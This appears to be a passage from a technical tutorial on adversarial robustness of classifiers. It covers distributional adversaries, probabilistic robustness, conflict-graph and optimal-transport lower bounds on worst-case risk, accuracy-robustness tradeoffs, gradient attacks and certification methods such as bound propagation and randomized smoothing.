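The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It is the smallest value of $(\mathbb{E}\|x-z\|^p)^{1/p}$ over all plans that carry inputs $x$ from the first distribution to inputs $z$ from the second. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) keeps the labels fixed by assigning an infinite distance to any change of label. As $p$ grows, long moves dominate the average, and at $p=\infty$ the distance depends only on the longest move.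 The distributions $Q$ within distance $r$ of $D$ are then those the adversary can reach by moving each input at most $r$, so the highest risk over this set equals the worst-case risk with balls of radius $r$. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

For finite $p$, the limit applies to an average, so the adversary can change some inputs by more than the limit if it changes others by less. In the earlier example of a company with employees at 36 and 44 hours, half at each, a cutoff at 40 withstands any misstatement of up to 3 hours. Suppose the manager can instead misstate records by 3 hours on average ($p=1$). Moving a record across the cutoff takes a change of about 4 hours, so the manager can falsify the outcome for up to 3/4 of the employees. For general $p$ the share is $(3/4)^p$, which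 is 9/16 at $p=2$ and tends to 0 as $p$ grows. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) shows in general that an adversary with a limit on the average is at least as powerful as one with the same limit on every input.

Finite-order Wasserstein sets look like a poor answer to the charge of pessimism only because this comparison uses the same number for both limits. Suppose the manager occasionally changes a record by 5 hours. A per-input limit of 5 hours puts the worst-case risk at 1, since every record can cross the cutoff. A limit of half an hour on the average change still allows 5-hour changes but caps the risk at 1/8. If tampering takes effort or risks discovery, the second limit may well be more realistic.

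A different kind of adversary leaves the inputs alone and changes how often each one occurs. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, analysed this model in August. Let $w(x,y)$ be the factor by which $Q$ multiplies the frequency of an example. The adversary may use any $Q$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\frac{w^q-qw+q-1}{q(q-1)}\right]\leq\beta,$$

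where $\beta$ is a budget and $q>1$ determines how heavily large factors count. At $q=2$ the expression in brackets is $(w-1)^2/2$. A budget of about 0.056 is then enough to make any tenth of the messages twice as common.

For errors counted as 0 or 1, the adversary's best plan is to raise the frequency of everything the classifier gets wrong by a common factor, and to lower the rest. At $q=2$, a short calculation shows that this turns an ordinary risk $R$ into

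$$\min\left\{1,\;R+\sqrt{2\beta R(1-R)}\right\}.$$

With $\beta=1/2$, an ordinary risk of 1 per cent becomes about 11 per cent, but a risk of 0 stays at 0 whatever the budget. Classifiers A and B would both have zero risk against this adversary, who can't produce $s$ or $t$ because neither occurs in $D$.

The new risk depends on the classifier only through $R$ and never falls as $R$ rises. This holds for every $q>1$, so ordinary ERM also minimises the reweighted risk on the sample, as earlier researchers had shown. Aigner-Horev and colleagues worked out how many examples this takes. In the realizable case the number is of order

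$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon},\;\frac{\beta^{1/(q-1)}}{\varepsilon^{q/(q-1)}}\right\}\left(d+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The second term comes from the formula for $q=2$. To keep the reweighted risk below a small $\varepsilon$, the learner must reduce the ordinary risk to roughly $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, and ordinary learning to that accuracy takes on the order of $\beta d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. In the agnostic case, the sample size still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for $q\geq2$, but it grows faster for smaller $q$, for example like $1/\varepsilon^3$ at $q=1.5$. ERM achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, but it can't always do so when the adversary alters the inputs.

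The argument for reweighting is that it never penalizes a classifier for errors on inputs that don't occur. Reweighting suits a spam filter whose mix of messages will change when a new campaign starts, or a model that moves from one hospital to another, but it doesn't help against someone who writes new messages to get past the filter.

### Ignoring rare bad versions

Probabilistic robustness keeps the perturbation sets but forgives a classifier for a small share of bad versions. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, put a probability distribution $V_x$ on the versions of $x$ and choose a tolerance $\tau$. The risk becomes

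$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\Pr_{z\sim V_x}[h(z)\neq y]>\tau\right],$$

so an input counts as an error only if more than a share $\tau$ of its versions fool the classifier. In the four-message example, with all versions equally likely, a tolerance of 0.1 gives the same risks as the worst case, 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B. A tolerance of 1/2 gives 0 for A and still 1/4 for B, which reverses the ranking. A tolerance that large would be odd in practice, but the reversal shows that $V_x$ and $\tau$ are substantive choices, much as $U$ is.

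Some later papers drop the tolerance and use the probability directly. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines robustness as the probability that a random perturbation does not fool the classifier. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets such a probability as the long-run share of perturbations that preserve the label. Averaged over inputs, this probability is 1 minus the random-version risk from the table. An average failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that every image fails on 1 per cent of its versions, or that one image in a hundred always fails. A tolerance can distinguish between these cases, but the average cannot.

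Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations account for most of the extra risk that comes from requiring worst-case robustness. Their clearest evidence comes from a linear classifier separating two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points under perturbations of bounded Euclidean size. As the number of features grows, the best probabilistic risk approaches the best ordinary risk for any fixed $\tau$ above 0 and up to 1/2, but a gap remains at $\tau=0$.

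In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. For an image of 3,072 numbers and the usual Euclidean radius of 0.5, a random perturbation typically moves the image by about 0.009 along the direction the classifier uses, and only one in a hundred moves it more than about 0.021 in the harmful direction. An adversary can move it the full 0.5. Robustness to 99 per cent of random perturbations is therefore easy to achieve, but it gives almost no information about robustness to the perturbation an attacker would choose.

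Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same thing. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. The third column is the share of images that the network labels correctly under at least 99 per cent of random perturbations. The last column is accuracy under perturbations found by deliberately searching for harmful ones. PGD and DALE are two forms of adversarial training.

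| Training method | Unperturbed | At least 99% of random changes | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The network in the last row is clearly the best if nobody is choosing the perturbations, and the worst-case risk would then be too pessimistic a guide, but the network is useless if somebody is choosing them. The same is true of word substitutions. A spammer needs to find only one bad version of a message, but a ten-word message with $4^{10}$ versions can have more than 10,000 bad ones and still pass at a tolerance of 1 per cent.

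A larger comparison makes the practical advantage of training specifically for probabilistic robustness less clear. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 229 networks trained by 13 methods on seven datasets. In most cases adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for it, and it also improved worst-case robustness. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unperturbed inputs and had smaller gaps between training and test performance. They still make sense for applications where noise is the only threat and accuracy on ordinary inputs must stay high.

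Robey and colleagues also made a statistical argument, which has held up less well. They built classes for which the worst-case problem needs many more examples than the probabilistic one, and noted that in some cases no number is enough. But they were counting the examples needed for the sample version of the problem to approximate the true one. The 2026 guarantees avoid this requirement because they cover learners that do more than fit the sample.

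*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite number of samples can verify that a classifier meets a probabilistic tolerance. This is true, but the remaining doubt is easy to quantify. If the true failure rate for an input were above 1 per cent, the chance of no failures in 299 random versions would be below 5 per cent. The worst case allows no such calculation, because one bad version among millions counts as an error and random draws will probably miss it.

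## Finding the lowest worst-case risk any classifier can reach

In the four-message example, no filter can have a lower worst-case risk than classifier B's 1/4, even with unlimited data and computing time. The spam message $x_1$ and the legitimate message $x_3$ can both become the text $s$, so any label for $s$ is wrong for one of them. With two labels, the error that such overlaps make unavoidable can be computed exactly.

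### The conflict graph

Feige and colleagues worked out the lowest worst-case risk for a learner who knows the distribution $D$, can look up the true label of any unperturbed input, and may use any classifier. Such a learner has nothing to learn from examples, so the only error left is the error the adversary can force.

Each input is a point in a graph, weighted by its probability. Positive inputs go on one side and negative inputs on the other, and an edge joins a positive to a negative if their perturbation sets share a version. The 2015 paper calls this an interference graph, and later papers call it a conflict graph. For the four messages, the graph has two edges, $x_1$–$x_3$ (which share $s$) and $x_2$–$x_3$ (which share $t$). Message $x_4$ has no edges.

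A deterministic classifier can't be right about every version of both ends of an edge, because it would have to give their shared version two labels. The inputs it fails on therefore include at least one end of every edge, which makes them a vertex cover. Their total weight is the worst-case risk, so the risk can't be lower than the weight of the lightest cover. Here the lightest cover is $\{x_3\}$, with weight 1/4. Classifier A fails on $\{x_1,x_2\}$, which is also a cover but weighs 1/2.

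Every cover $S$ also gives a classifier. Given a version $z$, the classifier finds the inputs outside $S$ that could have become $z$ and outputs their label, or any label if there are no such inputs. These inputs must all have the same label, since two with different labels would share $z$ and form an edge that $S$ misses. The classifier is therefore right about every version of every input outside $S$. If $S=\{x_3\}$, the only input outside $S$ that could have become $s$ is $x_1$, and the only one that could have become $t$ is $x_2$. Both inputs are spam, so the classifier labels both texts spam, as B does.

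The adversary's best plan comes from the same graph. If the adversary turns both $x_1$ and $x_3$ into $s$, any filter errs on one of them, so its risk is at least 1/4. In general, the adversary chooses a fractional matching, which gives each edge a weight $w(x,x')$ so that the weights at any input $x$ add up to at most $D(x)$. When $x$ arrives, the adversary picks the edge to $x'$ with probability $w(x,x')/D(x)$ and sends the version that $x$ and $x'$ share. Each edge's shared version then comes equally often from both ends, so the classifier's expected error is at least the total weight on the edges. In a graph with two sides, the heaviest fractional matching has the same weight as the lightest vertex cover, so neither player can improve on these plans.

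The best classifier depends on how common each message is. Suppose $x_3$ makes up half of all mail, $x_1$ a tenth, and $x_2$ and $x_4$ a fifth each. The lightest cover is now $\{x_1,x_2\}$, with weight 0.3, and A becomes the best filter. The adversary can force this much error by always turning $x_1$ into $s$ and $x_2$ into $t$, and by turning $x_3$ into $s$ 20 per cent of the time and into $t$ 40 per cent.

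Randomising can't lower the minimum. With the four messages equally likely again, let $a$ be the probability that a randomised filter calls $s$ spam. Its loss is at least $1-a$ on $x_1$ and at least $a$ on $x_3$, so its average loss over the four messages is at least 1/4. The same calculation works on every edge of a matching, so with two labels some deterministic classifier is always optimal. If the learner must choose from a limited class $H$, the weight of the lightest cover is still a lower bound, but $H$ may not contain a classifier that reaches it.

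### When there are too many inputs to list

Standard algorithms find the lightest cover in time polynomial in the number of inputs. This is too slow for ten-word messages, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ of them. But to classify one version $z$, a filter only has to determine which of the inputs that could have become $z$ are in the cover. Feige and colleagues assume that at most $k$ inputs could have become any one version.

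Their local algorithm answers this question for one input at a time by exploring the graph nearby, and its answers are all consistent with a single cover. If all inputs are equally likely, it starts from a nearly maximum matching, which an earlier local algorithm supplies edge by edge. It then looks for short paths that connect the input to an unmatched one and alternate between edges outside the matching and edges in it. The input goes into the cover if the shortest such path has an odd number of steps and stays out if the number is even. If no such path lies within the search distance, the input goes in only if it's on the side of the graph that the algorithm picked at random beforehand. Suppose the matching pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$. Then $x_3$ goes in because it is one step from the unmatched $x_2$, while $x_1$ is two steps from $x_2$ and stays out if the search reaches that far.

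The expected weight of the cover can be made arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the time per answer grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but the constants depend on $k$ and on the required accuracy. The method suits short lists of versions and needs true labels for the unperturbed inputs it uses.

### Continuous data and optimal transport

For inputs such as images, the perturbation sets are usually balls, and the matching becomes a problem in optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved the connection for two equally likely classes. Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of the two classes, the lowest worst-case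 risk is

$$R^*=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-T_r(P_0,P_1)\right],\qquad T_r(P_0,P_1)=\inf_{\pi}\Pr_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\left[\|x-x'\|>2r\right],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other. A pair at most $2r$ apart costs nothing, because the adversary can move both inputs to the midpoint. Any other pair costs 1. So $T_r$ is the smallest share of each class that must remain in pairs the adversary can't confuse. At $r=0$ the formula gives the lowest ordinary risk.

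Suppose half of a company's employees deserve no bonus and work between 30 and 40 hours, while the other half deserve one and work between 40 and 50, with hours spread evenly in each group. The manager can misstate anyone's hours by up to 1, and so can pair each employee who worked between 38 and 40 hours with one who worked exactly two hours more and report the midpoint for both. These pairs include a fifth of each group, so $T_r$ is at most 0.8 and the lowest risk is at least 0.1. A cutoff at 40 hours fails only on employees within an hour of it, who make up a tenth of each group, so its risk is 0.1 and no rule can do better. If the manager can misstate hours by up to 5, the pairs include everyone and the lowest risk is 0.5, the same as guessing at random.

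### More than two labels

With three or more labels, knowing which pairs of inputs conflict is no longer enough to find the lowest worst-case risk. For example, suppose three inputs with different labels are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. Any two can be perturbed to the same point once the perturbation radius reaches 1, but all three can only once it reaches about 1.15.

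To record this difference, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, replace the graph with a hypergraph, in which one edge can join several inputs. An edge $e$ joins any set of differently labelled inputs that have a version in common. Let $q_v$ be the probability that a classifier is right about input $v$ when the adversary picks the worst version. The highest possible worst-case accuracy is then the solution of a linear program,

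$$\max_{q\geq 0}\sum_v D(v)\,q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{v\in e}q_v\leq 1\ \text{ for every edge } e.$$

If the three corners are equally likely and the radius is 1.1, a deterministic classifier can correctly label every perturbed version of at most one corner, so its risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels when it receives a version shared by two corners is right half the time in the worst case for each corner, so its risk is 1/2. Randomising therefore lowers the risk here even though every classifier is available, which never happens with two labels. At a radius of 1.2, all three corners can be perturbed to the same point, and the lowest risk is 2/3 with or without randomising.

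Finding the best deterministic classifier also becomes NP-hard, because it amounts to finding the heaviest set of inputs with no edge between them in a general graph. *Robust Inference for Multiclass Classification* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2018) had already treated the problem as a game between learner and adversary and found sharp differences from the two-label case. The computation its near-optimal algorithm needs depends on the accuracy required, the largest number of inputs that one edge joins, and the largest number of edges that meet at one input, but not on the total number of inputs.

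### Lower bounds for image collections

Nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from, so researchers compute these bounds on finite collections of images. For two classes, they measure the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, mark the pairs at most $2r$ apart, and find the largest matching among those pairs. Bhagoji and colleagues did this with 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Under the maximum norm, the bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always 0 until the radius reached 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, the bound rose above 0 only after the radius passed 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

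Larger Euclidean radii give more informative results. The table shows the lowest possible worst-case risk, in per cent, that Dai and colleagues computed for telling apart the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 7.

| Euclidean radius | Whole training set | 1,000 training images per digit | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.60 | 1.93 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 10.98 | 8.77 | 7.73 |
| 3.5 | 25.87 | 22.83 | 21.81 |
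| 4 | not computed | 40.83 | 39.87 |

With all ten classes, the full linear program is too large to solve, but leaving out edges that join many inputs still gives a valid lower bound. At small radii, this weakens the bound very little. For CIFAR-10 at radius 3, adding 3 million edges that join three inputs and 10 million that join four didn't change it. Leaving out the larger edges also saves time. At radius 4, the computation took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with triples, and it hadn't finished after a day with sets of four.

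Trained networks had error rates far above these bounds. The best networks with a proof of robustness that Dai and colleagues found on a public leaderboard had worst-case error rates of 44 per cent on MNIST at radius 2 and 60 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, where the bounds are zero or close to it. Adversarial training on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships) also left an error near 60 per cent, at a radius where the optimum is close to 0 and giving every image the same label would produce an error of 67 per cent. This error was measured on the training images, so a failure to generalise doesn't explain the gap. Larger networks helped only at the smallest radius tested. Removing the images that even the optimal classifier can't always get right made the result slightly worse.

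*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to cross-entropy, the smooth loss that most networks are trained to minimise. It also reported a gap at larger radii.

Some of the gap may come from the bounds, because a finite collection contains only some of the conflicts in the full distribution. In the table, the bound at radius 3 rises from 8.77 to 10.98 per cent as the number of training images grows. Pydi and Jog tried to correct for this by replacing each image with a cloud of noisy copies. For two CIFAR-10 classes at Euclidean radius 3, the bound then rose from 0 to 25 per cent. But the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. For a pair at that distance, noise alone carries an image past the midpoint about 16 per cent of the time, so much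 of the 25 per cent comes from the noise rather than the adversary.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Networks trained to be robust usually do worse on unperturbed images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that this may be unavoidable, and constructed a distribution for which it is. In this distribution, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95 per cent of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Many weak features each equal $\eta y$ plus noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is a small number. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, any single one is nearly useless, but their average has the same sign as $y$ more than 99 per cent of the time.

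Now let the adversary change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, but it's enough to make the weak features of a negative input look exactly like those of a positive one. The classifier that averages the weak features then has an accuracy below 1 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for any classifier with ordinary risk $R$ on this distribution,

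$$\text{worst-case accuracy}\leq\frac{0.95}{0.05}R=19R.$$

A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore reach at most 19 per cent worst-case accuracy, and one with 96 per cent ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76 per cent.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose weak features look positive while the strong feature is $-1$. In unperturbed data, these include the 5 per cent of positive inputs with a misleading strong feature. Under attack, 95 per cent of negative inputs look the same way. A classifier that labels all such inputs negative misclassifies the first group but gets the second right, so it gains 19 points of worst-case accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy it loses. Using the strong feature alone gives 95 per cent accuracy on both measures. No classifier has higher worst-case accuracy, because that would require an ordinary risk above 5 per cent. Ordinary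 accuracy would then be below 95 per cent, and worst-case accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

The conflict between ordinary and worst-case risk doesn't arise for every distribution. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian clouds of the same shape. If the adversary's norm matches that shape, one linear classifier is optimal at every radius, so robustness doesn't raise ordinary risk. Otherwise, the best classifier changes with the radius. Suppose one feature has mean $2y$ and 400 others have mean $0.1y$, all with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the adversary can change each by up to 0.1. The best ordinary classifier uses every feature, and its ordinary risk is 0.2 per cent and its worst-case risk 9.0 per cent. The best robust classifier ignores the 400 weak features, which the adversary can erase, and its risks are 2.3 and 2.9 per cent. This increase in ordinary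 risk is much smaller than in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured the smallest maximum-norm distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection from a large photo collection).

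| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Images from different classes are always more than twice the usual perturbation radius apart, excluding a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. Yang and colleagues proved that if whole classes are more than $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image perturbed by at most $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the prediction doesn't change.

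The theorem is about the full distribution, but the measurements come from samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close images of different classes must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. Finding none is weaker evidence than it seems when the data has many features. If we draw 5,000 inputs of each label from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features, it's practically certain that every two inputs with opposite labels will be more than 4 apart in the maximum norm, because at least one of so many noisy features will differ by a lot. The adversary's radius is only 0.06, so the sample's conflict graph has no edges and the computed lower bound is 0, although the true minimum is 5 per cent.

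So the measured distances don't rule out the possibility that robustness unavoidably lowers accuracy on real images, and the constructed distribution doesn't show that it does. Tsipras and colleagues found some evidence of this on MNIST, where giving a linear classifier a larger number of weakly predictive pixels raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered its robustness. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that at least part of the loss comes from training methods. Their robust networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved two of the robust methods on both ordinary and perturbed test images.

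## Computing the worst version of an input and measuring a classifier's risk

To compare a trained network with the best possible classifier, we need to know the network's worst-case risk. For each test input $x$, we must determine whether the network misclassifies any version in $U(x)$. How hard this is depends on both the perturbation set and the classifier.

### Short lists and linear classifiers

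If $U(x)$ is a short list, a tester can run the classifier on every version. With at most $k$ versions per input, $n$ test inputs take at most $nk$ runs. For 1,000 ten-word messages with three substitutes for each word, this is 436,000 runs if the adversary may change up to two words and about a billion if it may change all ten. Either is feasible with a small spam filter, but images have too many versions to check this way. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, a change of up to 8 brightness steps either way allows about 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, or roughly $10^{3780}$ versions.

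For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst version directly. Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let the classifier answer $+1$ when $w\cdot x+b>0$. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right. An adversary who adds a change $\delta$ to $x$ alters the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$, so the lowest margin in a ball of radius $r$ is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\leq r}y\left(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\right)=y(w\cdot x+b)-r\|w\|_*.$$

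The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ over all changes $\delta$ of size at most 1. When the maximum norm measures the size of a change, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When the Euclidean norm does, it is the Euclidean length of $w$.

Take $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $b=0$, $x=(1,0.5,1)$ and $y=+1$. The margin before any change is $2-0.5+0.5=2$.

| Norm | Radius | Dual norm of $w$ | Lowest margin |
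|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Euclidean | 0.6 | about 2.29 | about 0.63 |

Under the maximum norm, the adversary moves every number as far as possible against the sign of its weight. At radius 0.6 this gives $(0.4,1.1,0.4)$, which the classifier gets wrong. The classifier still classifies the input correctly after any maximum-norm change below $2/3.5\approx0.57$ or any Euclidean change below about 0.87.

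The formula also explains why averaging many weak features gives no protection in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. The weights of an average add up to 1, so changing every feature by 0.06 moves the average by 0.06, however many features there are.

### Why neural networks are harder

Many image networks pass the value at each internal node through a rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\max(0,a)$. If we knew which units received positive values, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods could quickly find the worst version of the input that produces that pattern. But $N$ units have up to $2^N$ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them.

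Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause on a list, where each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

$$c=1-\max(0,\,1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

This is 1 if at least one of the statements $q_1,q_2,q_3$ is true and 0 if all three are false.

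The network must also reject values between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this step accepts $1/2$. The penalty $v-\max(0,2v-1)$ fixes this because it is zero at $v=0$ and $v=1$ and positive in between. The network's score is then the sum of the clause values, minus the number of clauses, minus this penalty for each variable. The score never exceeds 0, and it equals 0 only at an assignment that satisfies every clause.

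This becomes a question about robustness if the classifier outputs "yes" when the score is 0 and "no" when it is lower. It outputs "no" at the input where every variable is $1/2$. The maximum-norm ball of radius $1/2$ around that input contains every assignment, so some version in the ball changes the output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast, exact robustness test for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

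NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The method splits the problem into a positive and a negative case for one ReLU at a time, and only when necessary. Often, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle all the others. Even so, the time rose steeply with the radius. For one input, proving that no maximum-norm change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice took 6 seconds, and proving the same for 0.1 took four hours.

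### Searching with gradients

To show that a network fails on an input, a tester needs only one bad version, which need not be the worst. The standard way to look for one is projected gradient ascent, usually abbreviated PGD. It tries to raise a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because the count of errors is flat almost everywhere and so gives no direction to move in. For the maximum norm, the search goes as follows:

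1. Start at the original image $x$, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeping the label $y$ and the network fixed.
3. Move every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball by clipping each number to within $r$ of its original value, and to the range from 0 to 1.
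5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically tens of times, and stop if the network gives a wrong label. If it never does, try another random start.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$z_{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\left(z_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_z\,\ell(z_t,y)\right)\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the smooth loss and $\Pi_{U(x)}$ is the projection. On a linear classifier, a single step of size $r$ from $x$ lands on the worst version, apart from any clipping to the range from 0 to 1. On a network, the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of $z_t$, and the search may stop at a version that is merely worse than its neighbours.

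It may also never get started. Suppose the input is a single number $x=0$ with label $+1$, the radius is 1, and the network's score is

$$s(z)=1-10\max(0,\,z-0.8).$$

The network is wrong for every $z$ above 0.9, where the score is negative. But the score is constant up to 0.8, so a search that starts at 0 finds a gradient of zero and never moves. A random start has a 10 per cent chance of landing above 0.8, and from there the gradient leads to an error. The probability that fifty random starts all miss is about 0.5 per cent. With 3,072 numbers instead of one, the region with a useful gradient can be such a small share of the ball that no practical number of restarts will reach it.

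Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy for the same images. Bad versions that an attack misses also affect adversarial training, which runs such a search on its training examples, and any other learner that relies on an attack to find them.

### Proving that no bad version exists

A certificate is a proof that no version in $U(x)$ changes the classifier's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that this proves stability but not correctness, since a network can give the same wrong answer throughout a ball. So the tester also has to check that the answer for $x$ matches its label.

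A search can prove that an error exists, but if it finds none, the network may be safe or the search may have been poor. Certificates can prove that there is no error, though an input may be safe even when the method fails to produce one.

One family of methods, bound propagation, works out how high or low each value in the network can go, layer by layer, when the input ranges over the whole of $U(x)$. The aim is to show that the correct label's score stays ahead of every other. Suppose the input is a number $z$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the correct label leads by

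$$s(z)=1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the crudest bound is $s(z)\geq1.5-1-1=-0.5$, which proves nothing. This bound is too pessimistic because it lets $z$ be 1 and $-1$ at the same time.

A better method tracks how each bound depends on the input. Over this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(1+z)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is at most $(1-z)/2$. These bounds add up to 1 for every $z$, so the lead is always at least 0.5, and the method certifies the input.

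Branching also works here. If $z\geq0$, the second ReLU is zero and the lead is at least 0.5, and the case $z\leq0$ is symmetric. In a deep network, the gaps between the ReLUs and their lines accumulate over the layers, so verifiers usually need both techniques. They bound the lead with straight lines, and if the bound is negative, they split on a ReLU and try again in each half. They stop when every case has a positive bound, when they find a real counterexample, or when time runs out.

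### Certificates from Lipschitz constants and random noise

A second kind of certificate generalises the formula for linear classifiers. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input a distance $s$ never moves its vector of scores by more than $Ls$. If the top score leads the next by $M$, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt2}.$$

Any standard network without attention layers has such a constant. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an easy upper bound, but for an ordinary trained network this bound is usually too large to certify a useful radius. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers all have constants of at most 1, so that running the network once gives a usable certificate. They compare one of these with an ordinary network on a CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's top score led the next by 10.2, but moving the image a distance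 of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, and a lead of 0.34 is enough to certify that radius.

Randomised smoothing needs no special architecture. It takes any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, runs $f$ on the noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

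$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $p$. With two labels this simplifies to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma=0.5$, a vote of 84 per cent certifies a radius of about 0.5, and a vote of 99 per cent certifies about 1.16.

Moving the input by a distance $s$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $s$, and the old and new clouds still overlap. With two labels, the move lowers the leading answer's share the most if $f$ gives the other answer everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The share then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-s/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stays above one half as long as $s$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

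The guarantee applies only to $g$. Random perturbations give a guarantee only because smoothing replaces $f$'s answer with a vote. The original classifier $f$ may still have bad versions very close to $x$, so a company that certifies $g$ but deploys $f$ to save computing time has no guarantee.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling. If $f$ gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, then $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. A hundred times the computation therefore increases the radius by little more than half, and each certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. Using $g$ also requires many runs of $f$ for every prediction.

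### Estimating the risk from both sides

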